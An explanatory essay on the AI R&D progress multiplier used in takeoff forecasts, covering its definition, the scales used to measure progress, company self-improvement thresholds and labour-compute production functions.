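# The research progress multiplier in AI takeoff models: what it measures and whether research progress is linear in time

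## What the progress multiplier is

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing part of people's intellectual work to doing practically all of it better than people can. Forecasts of its length range from months to decades, and much of the spread comes from disagreement over how far AI will speed up AI research.

Progress in AI has two sources. One is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run their models. The other is software: the algorithms, training data and methods that turn a given amount of compute into capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives two examples of software progress: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Researchers combine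 the two sources in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company's new training method needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, its effective compute rises tenfold with the same chips. The essay offers a guess that software progress multiplies effective compute by about ten a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, so the pace that AI is supposed to multiply is very uncertain.

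Forecasters of a fast takeoff focus on software because its feedback loop is quick. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A takeoff could therefore, in principle, run on a fixed stock of chips. To predict how long it would last, a forecaster estimates how long the remaining research would take people without AI, then divides by the AI R&D progress multiplier, the factor by which AI shortens that time.

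### The definition and its fine print

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define the multiplier as the number of weeks the leading AI company would need, without using AI to speed up its work on software, to match one week of progress when its staff use AI freely. The forecast is a technical supplement to *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 of that story, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI, so its multiplier is 1.5. By January 2027, its newest model has raised the multiplier to 3.

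The progress multiplier covers all the time research takes, including the days a team spends waiting for an experiment to finish and the hours it spends writing code. A claimed multiplier of 3 therefore means much more than researchers typing, or even thinking, three times as fast.

The multiplier is also a relative speed, as an example in *AI 2027* shows. Suppose that ordinary research has been halving the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year, and that AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years, the AI-assisted company runs into the same limits after 18 to 37 days. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* missed this distinction. In effect, it let a permanent multiplier of 2 permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency,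 as if further gains never became harder to find. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports and corrects the error.

For this reason, Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude the exhaustion of easy ideas from the multiplier. They account for it in a separate estimate of how long humans alone would take to get from one capability level to the next. Shortages of compute for experiments, however, do lower the multiplier.

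Kokotajlo and Lifland add several clauses, which they call inelegant, to specify what the imagined company without AI looks like. The company still has AI, but its staff may use models only in a "static role": to generate synthetic training data, to train a smaller model on a larger one's output, or to serve as the subjects of experiments. They may not let AI improve the training process or help to think up, rank or carry out experiments. The aim is to count only AI's help with the kind of work human researchers do now. The static-role clause may matter more than it seems to, because the Epoch AI essay attributes most recent software gains to better data, including synthetic data. To the extent that AI supplies such data by a fixed method, its contribution is present on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

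The short form of the definition compares research with AI to research without it, but the longer form excludes only AI systems from after 2024. In the companion *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), Nikola Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had already made software progress 3 to 30% faster. If the speedup was 30%, a multiplier of 1.5 relative to a company with 2024 tools would be 1.95 relative to a company with none. This difference matters for the small multipliers of the first years, but hardly at all for a multiplier of 25.

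Kokotajlo and Lifland give the imagined company a workforce and a stock of compute projected from past growth, as though nobody had automated any research, and they use that same baseline for every real company. If they used a firm's current staff instead, a firm that dismissed the researchers AI had made obsolete would see its multiplier rise sharply even though its AI had not changed, because its unaided version would have almost nobody in it. An influx of chips would distort the multiplier in a similar way, since AI systems can make better use of large amounts of compute than people can. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the fixed baseline the "least bad solution" they have found. Its drawback is that the multiplier no longer measures how much more a company gets done than its present employees would manage alone.

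Both versions of the company may increase their compute only slightly, perhaps by 1% in total computing power and 1% in the size of the largest training run, because the multiplier is meant to measure software progress without gains from hardware. AI agents would probably also pursue different research from people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland ask the reader to reduce such differences to a single dimension "for simplicity". This requires some way to convert a week spent on one line of research into time spent on another, which the definition does not include.

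### Software speedup and overall speedup

A multiplier of 5 does not make AI as a whole advance five times as fast, because it applies only to software. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency and physical compute, so the growth rates of the two add up. Write s for the share of present progress that comes from software and M for the multiplier. If physical compute goes on growing as before,

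overall speedup = s × M + (1 − s).

*AI 2027* puts the software share at about half, so a multiplier of 5 gives an overall speedup of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3. As the multiplier grows, the contribution of compute becomes negligible and the overall speedup approaches half the multiplier. It is 13 for a multiplier of 25 and about 125 for one of 250. Lifland later raised the software share to 55%, which gives a speedup of 3.2 for a multiplier of 5.

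If the supply of chips stops growing, as it does in the takeoff forecast, the second term drops out, and a multiplier of 5 yields only 2.5 times the earlier combined pace of software and compute. Software research is still five times as fast as it would be unaided. A company with a multiplier of 5 can therefore truthfully report a speedup of 5, 3 or 2.5, depending on which paces it compares and whether its chip supply is still growing.

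For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR worked with forecasting specialists to define a "3X acceleration of progress" as faster growth of effective compute. This is an overall speedup, and by the arithmetic above, producing it without extra growth in chips would take a software multiplier of about 5. METR still found signs in the participants' written reasoning that some had understood the concepts differently.

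A speedup over a past rate of progress equals the progress multiplier only if AI contributed nothing to that past rate. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster than in 2026 within about a year and a half, if returns to research stay at recently estimated levels and no other bottleneck appears. A year of progress at the 2026 pace would then take about five weeks. But the 2026 pace already includes whatever help AI was giving at the time. If that help made progress 1.5 times faster, the tenfold speedup would correspond to a progress multiplier of 15.

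### The ladder of milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier to each of four hypothetical AI systems. The last column of the table converts each multiplier into the amount of unaided research that one day of AI-assisted research would match.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Multiplier | One day matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder but 30 times as fast, with 30 agents for every human researcher, on 5% of the company's compute | 5 | 5 days |
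| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments | 25 | 25 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpasses the best human researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the company's median researcher | 250 | about 8 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpasses the best human professionals by a margin of that kind at every cognitive task | 2,000 | about 5½ years |

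The first row shows that the multiplier can be far below the raw increase in labour. Thirty agents per researcher, each thirty times as fast as the best coder, speed up research by a factor of only 5, because people still choose the experiments, which still take time and chips to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 5 by multiplying guesses about several separate effects on the pace of research, which gave about 5.8, and then rounding down. They describe the 5 as "just a guess". They took the 25 mainly from small surveys of researchers.

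The two highest values rest on a shorter chain of reasoning. In an informal survey of current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer was that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would progress about 3.25 times as fast as one made up of median researchers, counting only research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The superintelligent researcher is defined as two such steps above the best human, which multiplies progress by 3.25 × 3.25, or roughly 10, and raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, the same logic suggested a further factor of almost 18, which the authors cut to 8 because they expected diminishing returns. Both values extrapolate from differences among a few hundred or thousand living researchers to levels of skill that none of them has. The extrapolation might be right, but no observation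 yet tests it directly.

In the December 2025 successor to this forecast, the same forecasters renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" and changed some of the milestones. The first main milestone is now an "automated coder", which can replace a project's whole coding staff but, unlike the earlier superhuman coder, doesn't have to meet a requirement of thirtyfold speed and numbers. The multiplier still compares research with AI to research without it.

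### Discoveries out of human reach

The definition of the progress multiplier starts to break down for the most capable AIs. It assumes that unaided people would have made the same progress in some number of weeks, and for some discoveries there may be no such number. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this problem themselves. They expect AI eventually to make discoveries that people never could have, just as human civilisation has discovered things that chimpanzees never could have. The multiplier for those discoveries is infinite, and they write that they "aren't sure how to handle this conceptually".

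They offer a way to interpret very large values. In their scenario the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, which they suggest treating as a blend of 1,000 in some domains, more in others, and infinity in the rest. But a single infinite term makes the mean infinite, so the figure of a million is better read as "enormous".

The multiplier is finite only if people could eventually reach the next milestone without AI, however slowly. If even one necessary step is beyond them, the human-only time is infinite and no finite multiplier describes what AI has done. Even a finite human-only time can be very uncertain. In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the step from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence would take 95 years of human-only work, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. They think the upper end is probably too high, but nobody could check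 an estimate of a million years of work by a fixed staff with a fixed stock of chips, or really even an estimate of 95 years.

### Where the idea comes from

The ideas behind the progress multiplier predate the term. In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson treated takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance was the growth in effective compute between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four powers of ten. With human investment alone, he expected effective compute to grow by about half a power of ten a year, so takeoff would last about eight years. He described this as a world where nobody deploys the new AI systems and developers use them only for demos, which is effectively the no-AI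 baseline, though he did not call it that.

In Davidson's fuller simulation, the takeoff lasted about twelve years without automation and about five with it, an average speedup of 2.4 for hardware and software together. Davidson derives this speedup from assumptions about which tasks AI takes over and how much the remaining ones slow progress, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate theirs by judgement and use it as an input. Davidson has since moved some way towards their method. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Houlden estimate three main parameters to feed into the model, one of which is the initial speedup of software progress.

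Davidson's 2023 framework also avoids infinite multipliers, but only by assuming that some finite amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. Better software then only reduces the finite amount of compute needed. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt this assumption because they think newer algorithms may reach capabilities that older ones could not have reached with unlimited compute. In that case, effective compute could be infinite too.

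Lifland and Jurkovic measure research progress in "2024-months", each the amount of progress the field made in a month at its 2024 rate. Lifland estimates the step to handling large codebases at 3 of them and the step to working without ready-made feedback at 6. The two forecasters add up all such gaps, then use the multiplier to convert the total into a shorter calendar time. Adding the gaps makes sense only if a month of unaided research is worth about as much at one stage as at another, and it is not obvious that research has ever advanced so evenly.

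## What a month of progress is measured in

A forecaster who claims that AI research now moves twice as fast as before needs a way to measure progress, but there is no agreed unit for the difference between two models' abilities.

Suppose a company with AI help gets from model A to model B in one month, and would have needed five months without it. The multiplier is 5 on any scale that puts B above A, because both times are for the same step. But nobody can observe how fast the company would have gone without AI. Forecasters usually estimate that pace from earlier years, when researchers were improving much weaker models, so they need a scale to compare a step between two weak models with a step between two strong ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also need one to add up "2024-months" of progress from different stages of development.

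### The scales in use

For its 2025 forecasting study, METR defined growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which compute would have to increase to match the later model's performance using the algorithms available when the earlier one was developed. The definition gives a team about three months to adapt those algorithms to the additional compute. On this scale, a month of progress is a percentage increase in effective compute. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold a year, or about 20% a month.

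It is hard to decide when two very different models have "the same performance". Researchers have often compared models by how accurately they predict text, but this misses later stages of training, such as those that produce reasoning models. METR therefore asked its forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. Effective compute has a clear unit, but applying it requires first comparing the models by other means.

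A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark by converting α × (C − D) to a percentage with an S-shaped curve, and a fitting procedure chooses the values that bring these predictions closest to the models' real scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so a model with a score of 150 isn't "50% more capable" than one with a score of 100. Only the differences between scores could be meaningful.

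Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. In a LessWrong comment, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) uses a trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's models, or 2.4 points a month, and so treats a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points as three weeks of progress. Individual scores are much less precise than that. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If points on the two indices are comparable, that interval covers almost three months of progress.

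The time horizon is METR's measure of how long a task a model can manage. According to IEEE Spectrum, researchers record how long people take on average to complete each of a set of tasks, give the same tasks to models, and find the task length at which a model succeeds with a chosen reliability, such as 50%. Early results showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, so a month of progress lengthened it by about 10%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

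METR's confidence interval for the last of these is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its upper limit. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports it as log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text the model has not seen. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, so a month of progress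 meant a drop of about 0.002 in the first period and 0.013 in the second.

Loss is the most precise of the four scales and the narrowest. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their losses are hard to compare.

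### How the scale changes the answer

Suppose the time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every 7 months for a year, then every 4 months for another year. It reaches 3.3 hours after the first year and 26 hours after the second. How much faster progress was in the second year depends on the unit. It was 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 times faster in doublings and about 10 times faster in hours, because the horizon grew by 2.3 hours in the first year and 23 hours in the second.

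Whether progress accelerated at all can depend on the scale. If the horizon had kept doubling every 7 months, progress measured in doublings would have been steady, but the gain in hours would have more than tripled from one year to the next. If a horizon grew from 1 hour to 2 and then to 3 in equal periods, progress would be steady in hours but slowing in doublings.

Measures of actual progress also differ. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%, in October of that year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. A forecaster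 could therefore defend any estimate from 1.4 to 3 for how many times faster progress became in 2024.

The contrast is starker for OpenAI's models. As thezvi observes, pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, or six and a half doublings. The two measures differ so much because most of OpenAI's gains in those years came from reasoning and post-training.

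Whether research progress is linear in time therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. Any record that keeps rising can be made a straight line by choosing a scale to fit it. In the extreme case, if each model were scored by the date when the best AI first reached its level, past progress would be exactly one month per month. Linearity is informative to a forecaster only if the scale was chosen for other reasons and progress on it turned out to be steady.

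### Whether equal steps are really equal

There is a strong argument that none of these scales has natural intervals. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another at its tasks, but not that the step from 20% to 30% is as large as the step from 80% to 90%. The index formula doesn't solve this problem, because the number of points each step is worth depends on the S-shaped curve it uses. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and rank the models in almost the same order, but put different gaps between them.

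Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models are especially good. An index that includes more of these tests may show faster progress even if ability across all kinds of work is rising steadily. METR's longer tasks may favour the same models, in which case the index and the time horizon are not independent evidence of a speedup in 2024.

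Hours have a true zero and a real unit, but they are a poor measure of ability. According to Lee, Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier. If ability were proportional to hours, those two months would have brought as much progress as the whole earlier history of computing. Equal falls in loss don't seem to bring equal gains in ability either. OpenAI stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

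Despite this, forecasters mostly use logarithms, counting doublings or powers of ten, and they have decent reasons. The formula for the overall speedup, s × M + (1 − s), works only on a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of chips and algorithms add up. A doubling also means the same thing in minutes as in hours. And historical trends have been fairly straight on logarithmic scales for years at a time, so forecasters can speak of a past rate.

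None of this proves that every doubling adds the same amount of ability, but a takeoff forecast only needs equal steps to take roughly equal amounts of unaided research. Whether doublings meet that condition is an empirical question, and if good ideas get harder to find, later doublings will take longer. In a footnote to their definition of the multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they left out diminishing returns partly because the obvious ways to include them are "highly sensitive" to whether one takes the logarithm of the chosen metric.

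### Measuring down and measuring up

Even with effective compute as the agreed scale, there are two ways to measure the value of better software. Measuring down means fixing a result and calculating how much less compute the new methods need to reach it. One example is the fall in compute needed to train a GPT-4-class model. Measuring up, as in METR's definition, means taking the best new result and estimating how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match it.

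The two agree if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose an old method gains 1 point on some test for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new method gains 1.5 points for the same increase. Both methods score the same at 1 unit of compute. If a company now has 100 units, the old method gains 2 points and the new one gains 3.

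- Measured down, the new method needs about 22 units to gain 2 points, so it saves a factor of 4.6.
- Measured up, the old method would need 1,000 units to gain 3 points, so the new one is worth a factor of 10.

If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, the same invention is worth eight months of progress when measured by how much less compute it needs to match the old method, and twelve months when measured by how much more compute the old method would need to match it. With 10,000 units of compute to spend, these differences in compute become factors of 22 and 100.

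Some kinds of progress look much larger when measured by the compute needed to match last year's results than by what the best models can do, or the reverse. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, counts mainly by the first measure because it reproduces an existing ability with far less compute but doesn't extend what the best models can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that distillation accounts for some of the improvement in models at a fixed amount of compute. A method that works only in very large training runs adds little by the first measure and a great deal by the second.

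Measuring up is more relevant to forecasting takeoff, because the forecast is about how soon AI reaches abilities it has never had. But researchers usually have to extrapolate the older algorithms' performance at the larger scale, because few companies would spend a fortune to train an obsolete design. They can measure down with a series of cheap experiments, so the evidence for that quantity is better.

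### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

The progress multiplier and the speedup over the past rate can differ even if AI contributed nothing in the earlier period. A simple formula connects them:

speedup over the past rate = progress multiplier × (today's pace without AI ÷ past pace).

The term in brackets equals 1 only if unaided research would have kept its old pace. It could have slowed because the remaining problems are harder, or sped up because the company has hired more researchers and bought more chips. The table shows how much such changes matter, assuming AI contributed nothing in the past period.

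| What changed | Past pace | Pace today | Pace today without AI | Speedup over the past rate | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research has grown harder | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Staff and compute have grown | 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| AI just makes up for harder research | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

An outside observer would see a 40% acceleration in both of the first two rows, but AI has doubled the pace of research at one company and raised it by 8% at the other. The observer would see no acceleration in the last row, although that company would move at half its present speed if it lost its AI systems.

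To tell these cases apart, an observer would need to know how the company's inputs have changed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track such things as the number of researchers, how they spend their time and how the company divides its compute between uses. They warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. Even with complete records of staff and chips, the observer would still have to estimate how much harder research has become.

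Headlines rarely distinguish the two ratios. In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as a 2x speedup of AI research. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but because the 2x is relative to a past rate, the multiplier could be above or below 2.

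### Forecasts and company rules in months of progress

In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in predicting world events) whether effective compute would grow by as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have grown by a factor of a million in total, and would have to grow by another factor of a million in the two-year period.

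The baseline is an observed past rate, and growth from any cause counts, including a larger supply of chips. METR also described the same event more loosely, as every year bringing as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. This second baseline would be harder to triple if progress sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI's measures suggest.

The specialists' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that improvements after pretraining were the most likely to speed up. When the groups were told to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The specialists considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could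 replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These medians are only a rough guide to informed opinion in 2025, because there were 18 participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

AI companies have written similar comparisons into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set its highest threshold for AI self-improvement at a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This is a fivefold speedup measured in model generations, which have no fixed size. A superhuman research agent would also meet the threshold. A lower threshold in the same document was based on labour, and required help equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable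 mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024.

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The difference is large, because doubling research labour does not necessarily double progress.

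Under the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

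Anthropic thus requires overall progress to show both a multiplier of 2 and a speedup of 2 over the past rate. None of the companies in the table would qualify. The July revision explicitly excludes the company in the last row, because a large benefit from AI is not enough if progress is flat or slowing. Other factors may keep cancelling it out.

Anthropic also specifies a logarithmic scale. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress means growth by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. If physical compute still triples, as in Anthropic's example, software would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of software progress at the normal rate of tripling each year. Doubling overall progress therefore corresponds to a software multiplier of 3.

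On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the filing had said only that it "may imminently" do so. The company explained that it had relied on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on observations of its current models. The day before the announcement, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the rule allows for expected progress, but the announcement is therefore a forecast, not a measurement of a doubled pace. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the company, saying that from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy,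 the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not require measuring the speed of progress. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. A company only needs to know whether a model is above or below a limit, so it can apply the limit even if equal falls in loss are not equal amounts of progress.

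## How faster work becomes faster progress

In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI had increased their own output, and the median estimate was fourfold. The company cited the result when it described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but published almost nothing about the survey questions. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't imply a progress multiplier of 4. AI doesn't speed up some parts of research, experiments need compute, which doesn't increase just because people work faster, and "four times as productive" can mean several things.

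### Four meanings of "more productive"

Ryan Greenblatt separates the meanings in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), an essay prompted by the survey:

- **Serial labour acceleration** is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, at everything from coding to meetings, to match without AI what they achieve with it.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** is the factor by which the company would have to grow to do the same, if the new people were as skilled and as well informed as the present ones.
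- **Current work acceleration** is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **The share of work done by AI** is a percentage, such as the proportion of new code that models write.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, and AI now lets her code ten times as fast. If she keeps the same hours, she produces ten times as much code. That week's work would take 200 + 20 = 220 hours by hand, so her current work acceleration is 5.5. But she would never have written most of that code without AI, because much of it is worth having only if it takes little time to write. Her old tasks alone would now take 22 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.8. Her serial labour acceleration is somewhere between 1.8 and 5.5, depending on how useful the extra code is. AI might be writing all of her code in either case, so the share of code it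 writes is a poor measure of her acceleration.

A parallel acceleration is worth less than a serial one of the same size, because ten people cannot carry out ten successive steps at once and they have to coordinate. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making every researcher 30 times faster would speed up research by a factor of 7, and that then multiplying the number of researchers by 30 would speed it up by a further factor of 3. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. That amounts to a parallel acceleration of about 1.7, and the equivalent serial acceleration would be smaller.

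Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was a serial acceleration of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

### From labour to progress

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. For AI software research, the two main inputs are labour and experiment compute. If a company's staff worked four times as fast and also had four times the compute for experiments, research would progress four times as fast. If only the staff sped up, each unit of their work would have a quarter as much compute, and research would progress less than four times as fast.

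Greenblatt suggests the following formula for how much less:

software progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, the most common form in economics. Its exponents sum to 1, so multiplying both inputs by four multiplies progress by four. The formula gives the pace of research at one moment and doesn't account for ideas gradually running out.

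If labour accelerates fourfold and compute stays the same, software progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 times as fast, which he rounds to 1.75. To double the rate of overall progress, a company needs a software multiplier of 2.5, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That requires a labour acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

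He is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible in either order. The table repeats the calculation for both.

| Labour exponent | Compute exponent | Software progress at 4x labour | Overall progress at 4x labour | Labour acceleration that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

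The same survey answer could thus mean that AI has sped up overall progress by a third or already doubled it. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. If its uplift means serial labour acceleration and two thirds of progress comes from software, that estimate corresponds to a labour exponent of only 0.25. Greenblatt doubts this estimate and notes that the required uplift is around 8 in the AI Futures Project's model, the successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate.

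### When experiments are the bottleneck

Under a Cobb–Douglas function, enough labour can make research arbitrarily fast on a fixed stock of chips, although each doubling of speed takes more labour than the last. Many sceptics of a fast takeoff reject this assumption of unlimited speed because ideas eventually need testing, which takes compute.

The more general CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") can represent both views. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At σ = 1 the function is Cobb–Douglas. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, like left and right shoes, and the scarcer input limits the output. If compute stays fixed and labour speeds up by a factor L, then

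software progress = [0.45 + 0.55 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here 0.45 and 0.55 are weights instead of exponents. At σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/L), which stays below 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, however fast the researchers become.

| Labour acceleration | Progress if σ = 0.5 | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
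| 30 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 45 | 320 |

The three versions differ by about 4% at Greenblatt's estimate for early 2026, which is far too little to detect in a company's records. They differ by a factor of more than 100 at a thousandfold acceleration. A forecaster could therefore fit today's evidence well with any of these functions and have almost no idea what full automation would bring. Greenblatt favours something close to Cobb–Douglas, but only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

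*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate σ from data. Whitfill and Wu inferred it from how companies divide their spending between staff and compute. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. They collected figures on staff, pay, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

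Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so testing an idea near their scale took a larger experiment each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, defined as its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. In this version σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

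The data are weakest where the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how each company divided its compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute every year, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, on data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which is just low enough to imply complements.

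Which version is closer to the truth probably depends on how well small experiments predict results at full scale. If they predict them well, a clever team can rely on tests that need little compute, which favors the first version. But if some methods show their advantage only in very large runs, more thinking can't replace the compute those runs require.

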